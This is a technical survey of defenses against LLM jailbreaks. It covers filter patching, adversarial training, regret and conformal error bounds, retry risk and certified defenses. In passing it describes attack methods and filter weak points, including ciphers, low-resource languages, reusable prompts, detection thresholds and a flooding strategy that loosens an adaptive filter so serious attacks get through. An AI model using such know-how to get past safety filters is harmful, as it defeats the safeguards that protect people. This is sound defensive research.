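Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter could learn from a single example of a jailbreak. They used six kinds of jailbreak and models that are now outdated. For each kind, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the example, and the researchers trained the filter on them. The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for variants held out of training, such as Morse code when the filter had been trained on the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes. On average, about 12% of attacks succeeded without the imitations and 1.3% with them.

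This is good evidence that one repair can stop many related attacks, but the theorem requires a repair to stop all of them. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants in advance, so no attacker could study the patched filter and look for attacks it still missed.

OpenAI has trained models against an attacker that adapts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that learned mainly to write prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI model processes. In one experiment, each time the defending model learned to resist a strategy, the attacker switched to another. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted more than half of the attacks in every group held out of training, and up to 89% in one group. The training therefore protected the model against many attacks that nobody had patched individually,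 but Wallace and colleagues still consider robustness far from solved.

Some families of attack are hard to repair. Sangfor's automated system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months, according to Ming and colleagues. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The system failed twice because the models that write its training examples are weak in such languages, and staff had to take over. The theorem allows for imperfect repair, but it assumes that every new attempt has some minimum chance of success, which is doubtful when each attempt fails for the same reason.

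### Whether repairs last

Updates that undo earlier repairs, even rarely, can prevent complete coverage. Suppose the moderator finds and repairs each open attack with probability 0.01 per round, but each update reopens each repaired attack with probability 0.001. With 1,000 attacks, about 91 will be open on average in the long run.

Sangfor's system tries to prevent this by training each version from the original base model on examples from every earlier threat. Ming and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of blocked requests that were harmful. The filter scored 96.65 out of 100 on jailbreaks in classical Chinese when it first learned to stop them. Over the next five versions, the score never fell below 95.23, and it ended at 96.24.

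The rule allows the system to deploy a new version that loses up to five points on an earlier threat. The system compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could add up without breaking the rule, although they didn't in these six versions.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters still stop older attackers after training against newer ones. They trained groups of attackers and filters against each other. The attackers rewrote harmful requests to get them past the filters, and the filters learned from the results. Attackers saved a quarter of the way through training succeeded against the final filter 5.1% of the time, and those saved halfway through succeeded 6.4% of the time. The final attackers succeeded more often, at 9.3%, so the filter hadn't forgotten how to stop the older ones.

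Training a guardrail only against the newest attacker is riskier than training it against earlier attackers as well. When Man and colleagues left out the earlier attackers, attack success against the guardrail rose from 31.1% to 36.2%.

Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing set of known attacks that every new filter must block, together with harmless requests that it must allow. Testing an update against this set would show whether it lets a known attack through again, but not whether it still stops other attacks from the same family.

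### Whether discovery keeps up with attackers

Discovery fails completely if the moderator's detector can't recognise a kind of attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that detects prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. In the paper's own tests, the filter usually needed only two updates to reach its best defence against a new jailbreak. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation that look like ordinary text, the detector flagged none of it. For those threats ε was zero, so more rounds would not have helped.

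Sangfor's detector looks for unfamiliar topics, but it alerts staff only after it finds at least 30 similar conversations. The company learns of rarer attacks only if customers report them or its security team finds them. An attacker who uses a jailbreak twice and tells nobody could go unnoticed for a long time.

Automated attackers can search continuously, and training a filter against them helps. In Pahwa and colleagues' experiment, the attack success rate on a fixed set of test prompts fell from 36.0% without a filter to 4.6% with the final one. The rate was 8.9% with WildGuard, a published filter of the same size. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from 3.5% before the joint training to 3.8% after it.

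The filter benefited from training with attackers that kept learning. By the end of training, those attackers succeeded against it 9.3% of the time, compared with 18.6% against a filter that had trained only with an attacker that never improved. But 9.3% is still far from complete coverage, and attackers that could keep training against the finished filter might do better.

Man and colleagues' guardrail stopped improving after two updates. On the training tasks, average attack success fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first update and to 32.7% after the second, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% over two more. Each new attacker did better than its predecessor against the current guardrail, by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points, although one task accounts for about 1.5 points.

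If all three assumptions held on a fixed set of attacks, the attackers' success rate would eventually fall to zero. The levelling off could mean that repairs fail, that updates reopen old attacks, or that attackers find new ones as fast as the guardrail learns. A moderator can't distinguish these causes using the success rate alone, and would also have to record, for each successful attack, whether the filter had ever stopped it before and whether anyone had already tried to fix it.

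## Average loss, error rates and single breaches

A filter that lets through 9.3% of automated attacks might be good enough against insults but far too weak against requests for help with a biological weapon. One breach there (a jailbreak that obtains a harmful answer) could do more harm than everything else the filter misses in a year. Regret guarantees limit the moderator's total loss, but a total within that limit can still include many breaches.

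### What a regret bound permits

Suppose each request is a round and each breach adds 1 to the loss. With ten filters, Hedge's regret bound is 1,073 for a million requests and 10,730 for a hundred million. The bound on average regret falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 per request, as "no regret" requires, but the total number of extra breaches allowed grows tenfold. These are in addition to the breaches that the best single filter would have let through.

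Capping every loss at 1 also hides severity. If an offensive joke and a recipe for nerve gas both cost 1, a filter that stops 100 more jokes and lets through one more recipe looks better by 99. The moderator can weight breaches by severity, but the theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, so it has to divide every loss by the largest one. If a wrongful refusal costs 1 and the worst breach costs M, converting the result back to the original units multiplies the bound by M:

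$$M\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

For M = 10,000 and a million requests, the bound is about 10.7 million. A filter that refused every request would lose at most one million, so the bound allows an excess more than ten times that loss. The bound on the average excess falls to 1 per request after about 115 million requests. This number grows with the square of M, so if a breach is ten times worse, it takes 100 times as many requests.

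*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* replaces the sum of losses with a product. Each round's payoff is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, and their product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Suppose the risk in each of T rounds is 1/√T, which tends to zero as T grows. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 1% a round, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 10⁻⁴⁴. The paper therefore requires the total regret, not just the average, to tend to zero.

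Its algorithm achieves this by asking a mentor, such as a human reviewer, about any input that differs too much from those the mentor has already handled. The share of rounds in which it asks also tends to zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), explains that total regret shrinks as the planned horizon gets longer, not as the rounds go by. The moderator must therefore choose the horizon first and set the algorithm's caution to match.

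The guarantee requires the mentor's decision on one input to be nearly as safe on similar inputs. Jailbreakers look for exceptions to this, such as a harmful prompt that looks much like a harmless one. The mentor's rule must also belong to a class that an algorithm could learn if catastrophes were impossible. The paper proves that, in general, an agent that seldom asks for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

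### Trying again

Suppose each attempt to get a certain harmful answer succeeds with probability 0.1%. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

After 3,000 attempts it is 95%. At the average pace of the testers in Anthropic's latest filter bounty, that would take about 26 hours.

Attackers may not need to change the prompt, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests many times. Every request seemed to succeed when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but the success rate was 50% when a language model graded the answers. Repeated attempts are a real danger, but checking only for refusal phrases can exaggerate it.

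The average success rate doesn't determine how much attackers gain by retrying. If every harmful request has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, 1,000 attempts at each will obtain answers to about 63% of them. If one request in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest never do, the average is also 0.1%, but retrying obtains no additional answers.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model these differences between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution for probabilities. The share of requests that still fail after N attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to $N^{-a}$, where a small $a$ means that many requests almost never succeed. If 60% still fail after 100 attempts, 24% still fail after 1,000 attempts when $a$ is 0.4, and 48% when $a$ is 0.1. Using 100 attempts per request,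 the method predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

Feng and colleagues assume that repeated attempts at the same request are independent. A reusable jailbreak violates this assumption, because one success makes the next far more likely. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt, one after another, with a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, we expect one success. If the first person to succeed publishes the prompt, and it then works for everyone after them, we expect about 368. The chance of at least one breach is 63% either way, so assuming independence gives the right risk of a first breach but greatly underestimates the total harm.

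Attackers can use the same jailbreak, a single string of adversarial text, with several harmful requests and several models, according to Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

To distinguish lucky prompts from reusable ones, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. A prompt that works half the time succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability 99.9%, but succeeds all ten times with probability 0.1%. A prompt worth sharing, such as one that works 99% of the time, succeeds all ten times with probability 90%.

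### Holding an error rate steady

The moderator can aim for a fixed error rate instead of limiting regret. Gibbs and Candès (2021) give a simple method for this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They designed it for prediction sets, such as a range that should contain tomorrow's stock volatility 90% of the time, but it also works for a filter's cutoff.

Suppose the moderator is willing to miss a share α of jailbreaks. We count each jailbreak as a round. In round $t$, the filter sets its cutoff so that it would have missed a share $\alpha_t$ of earlier jailbreaks. If $\alpha_t$ is below 0 it blocks everything, and if $\alpha_t$ is above 1 it allows everything. After each jailbreak, the moderator updates this level:

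$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the jailbreak got through and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the level by 0.00495 and a block raises it by 0.00005, so it takes 99 blocks to cancel one miss.

For any sequence of inputs, the number of misses in T rounds differs from the target number, αT, by at most

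$$1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}$$

This limit doesn't grow with T, so the average error rate approaches α.

The proof relies on the level staying roughly between 0 and 1. The level rises when it is below 0, because the filter then blocks everything, and falls when it is above 1, because the filter then misses every jailbreak. The overall miss rate must therefore be close to the target, or the level would leave this range. The proof assumes nothing about the attackers, so the guarantee holds even if they adapt to everything the filter does. Like mistake bounds, it involves no comparator.

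With 73,000 jailbreaks a year and a starting level of 0.01, the bound keeps misses between 531 and 929. The proof gives a tighter upper limit of 733, because the level starts only slightly above the lowest value it can reach. But the number of breaches still grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The lower limit also means that a filter that misses fewer jailbreaks than its target allows gets looser until it misses enough.

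Attackers can exploit this by first sending 19,800 blatant jailbreaks that the filter blocks, which raises the level from 0.01 to 1. Up to about 200 serious attacks can then get through in a row, and the error rate will still be about 1%. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) points out that controlling the error rate at each moment, instead of over the long run, requires assumptions about the data.

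A moderator can prevent this by never letting the level rise above 0.01. The upper limit of 733 still holds, and the filter misses at most three jailbreaks in a row. But three misses push the level below zero, and the filter then blocks every request until it has stopped another 97 jailbreaks. At 200 jailbreaks a day, that would take about half a day, during which honest users get no answers.

The method also requires the moderator to learn about every miss. Suppose it records every jailbreak it blocks but only one in 50 of those it misses. If the recorded miss rate is 1%, about 34% of jailbreaks are actually getting through.

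### Meeting the target without useful decisions

A filter that blocked 99 of every 100 requests without reading them would miss about 1% of jailbreaks. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar rule as a baseline. The rule alternates between sets that contain every possible answer and sets that contain none, so it achieves the target error rate exactly but provides no information about the correct answer.

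A target of missing jailbreaks on at most 1% of all requests would be just as meaningless, because jailbreaks are so rare that a filter could meet it by allowing every request.

Regret can expose a useless rule. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) measures regret with the pinball loss, which penalises a threshold in proportion to its distance from the correct value. The penalty rate differs for thresholds that are too high and too low, so that the best fixed threshold has roughly the target error rate. Suppose thresholds range from 0 to 1, the correct value is always 0.5, and the target is 1%. A rule that meets the target by switching between 0 and 1 loses about 0.0099 a round on average. A fixed threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, so the rule's regret grows linearly.

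But low regret doesn't guarantee the right error rate either, as Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) explain in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*. Suppose the correct threshold varies widely and the learner's threshold is always 0.001 too low. The learner's pinball loss is tiny and every fixed threshold does much worse, so it has no external regret. Yet it makes an error in every round. Attackers who keep their prompts just beyond the filter's current cutoff could produce this pattern.

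Swap regret solves both problems. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, low swap regret on the pinball loss is equivalent to having the right error rate at each threshold the learner uses. The alternating rule fails this test because its error rate is 0% at one extreme threshold and 100% at the other.

### Learning when to abstain from partial feedback

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for controlling the error rate without seeing the correct answers. A language model answers a question if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise says "I don't know". The user marks each answer right or wrong. The goal is to keep the proportion of given answers that are wrong below α.

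The system learns its threshold with a variant of EXP3. With a target of 5% and 30,000 questions, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, about 0.056 for an abstention and about 0.99 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer adds as much loss as about 18 abstentions.

Lee and colleagues bound external regret, because they compare the system with the best fixed threshold on the questions that actually arrived. External regret is usually a poor guide when attackers adapt, but here it is enough to control the error rate. One of the available thresholds always abstains, and its loss is the same whatever anyone asks. The system's total loss can exceed that known amount by at most its regret, $R_T$. Rearranging gives

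$$\text{wrong answers} - \alpha \times \text{answers} \le \frac{\text{answers} + (1+\lambda) R_T}{\lambda}$$

where λ is the weight on errors, which they set to √T. With 1,000 thresholds and a million questions, the paper's regret bound limits the excess to about 13,000 wrong answers, with 95% confidence. That is 1.3 percentage points above the target if the system answers everything, but about 12 points if it answers only one question in ten.

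The system gets more information from each piece of feedback than ordinary EXP3 does. If it answers a question, every lower threshold would have given the same answer, so the user's mark applies to those thresholds too. This removes a factor of √N from the regret bound, which is about 32 for 1,000 thresholds.

In one test, a language model chose questions to make the system fail. The model first asked only hard questions, so the system abstained more. It then mixed in easy questions on which the system was underconfident, but the error rate stayed below the 20% target. An average can still hide a higher error rate on some questions. In another test, a fifth of the questions came from a harder set. The overall error rate was 7% to 8%, within the 10% target, but the rate on the harder questions was roughly 16% to 21%.

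A moderator would need different feedback, because a jailbreaker who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to mark it as wrong.

### Certificates for single prompts

A certificate covers a particular prompt instead of an average over many prompts. Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check, which certifies that adding a limited amount of text can't hide a harmful prompt from a filter.

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
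2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original prompt. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check blocks every such attack, including those nobody has invented yet, no matter how often the attacker tries or what they know about the filter.

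Its certified accuracy equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful prompts. This was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with a small classifier trained for the task. When erasing up to 20 tokens, the two versions correctly passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts.

The computing cost depends on where the attacker may add text. The table gives approximate numbers of checks for a prompt of 100 tokens.

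| Where attackers may add tokens | Tokens added, at most | Filter checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,800 |
| Anywhere, separately | 3 | 167,000 |
| Anywhere, separately | 6 | 1.3 billion |

In the paper's tests, covering six separate tokens took the small classifier an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, 1,800 checks would flag it 83% of the time. In practice the shortened versions are similar, so false alarms tend to coincide. But erasing text can itself cause false alarms. "How do people pick locks, and which lock should I buy to stop them?" is harmless, but erasing the second half leaves a question that a filter might block.

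The certificate doesn't cover attacks outside the set it assumes. If someone writes a harmful request in cipher or as part of a story, deleting a few words doesn't recover a plain harmful prompt. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks that were already public. The success rate was the same however much text erase-and-check erased.

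### Certificates by majority vote

Other methods make several randomly altered copies of a prompt and take a majority vote on whether to refuse. The first of these, SmoothLLM, changes random characters. Its guarantee assumed that changing a certain number of characters always breaks the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) says this rarely holds, and derives a weaker but more realistic guarantee by assuming only that the attack usually fails after that many changes.

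Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair the altered copies before the model reads them. They prove that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if each of N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

For ε = 0.05, this is 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with 100. If an attack survives the alterations well enough that each copy leads to a refusal only 40% of the time, voting lowers the chance of refusal further, to about 2% with 101 independent copies.

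Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, give the model copies of a prompt that each keep a random subset of its tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps ten, and 90% of copies lead to a refusal. If an attacker changes four tokens, about 35% of copies contain a changed one. Even if all of those switched from refusal to compliance, a 55% majority would still lead to a refusal, so the decision is certain to stand, but a fifth changed token could reverse it.

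If each copy keeps 50 tokens, the model has more text to work with, but one changed token appears in half the copies, so not even one change can be certified. The paper's formula would certify three changes here. That can't be right, because about 88% of copies would then contain a changed token, and the model could get all of those copies wrong.

Certificates that cover changes anywhere in a prompt usually allow for only a few changes. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. They certified another detector against an average of 6.41 changes when attackers could alter only the end of the prompt. Translating a request into another language changes nearly every token, which is usually far more than either certificate covers.

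Some recent "certificates" are really error rates. *Lumos* (2025) certifies the share of safe answers over randomly chosen jailbreaks, which was at least 79% for the prompts on which one small model did best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits the share of missed attacks, but only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the test data. It excludes adaptive attackers and does not resolve how to limit false refusals at the same time.

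### When averages are the right measure

Many harms, such as spam and insults, are frequent but small, and their total matters more than any single case. False refusals are the clearest example. On a service with a million honest requests a day, cutting the refusal rate from 1% to 0.05% would prevent 9,500 false refusals a day.

Averages can also account for severe harm if the moderator knows the probabilities. Suppose again that the worst breach does as much harm as 10,000 wrongful refusals. If a stricter filter refuses 5,000 more honest requests a year but lowers the expected number of such breaches from two to one, it reduces total expected harm by the equivalent of 5,000 wrongful refusals.

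Rare breaches provide too little data to estimate those probabilities. Suppose one filter allows a worst-case breach every ten years on average and another every five. The chance of a year without any is about 90% for the first and 82% for the second. A moderator comparing their records after one year would usually see no difference.
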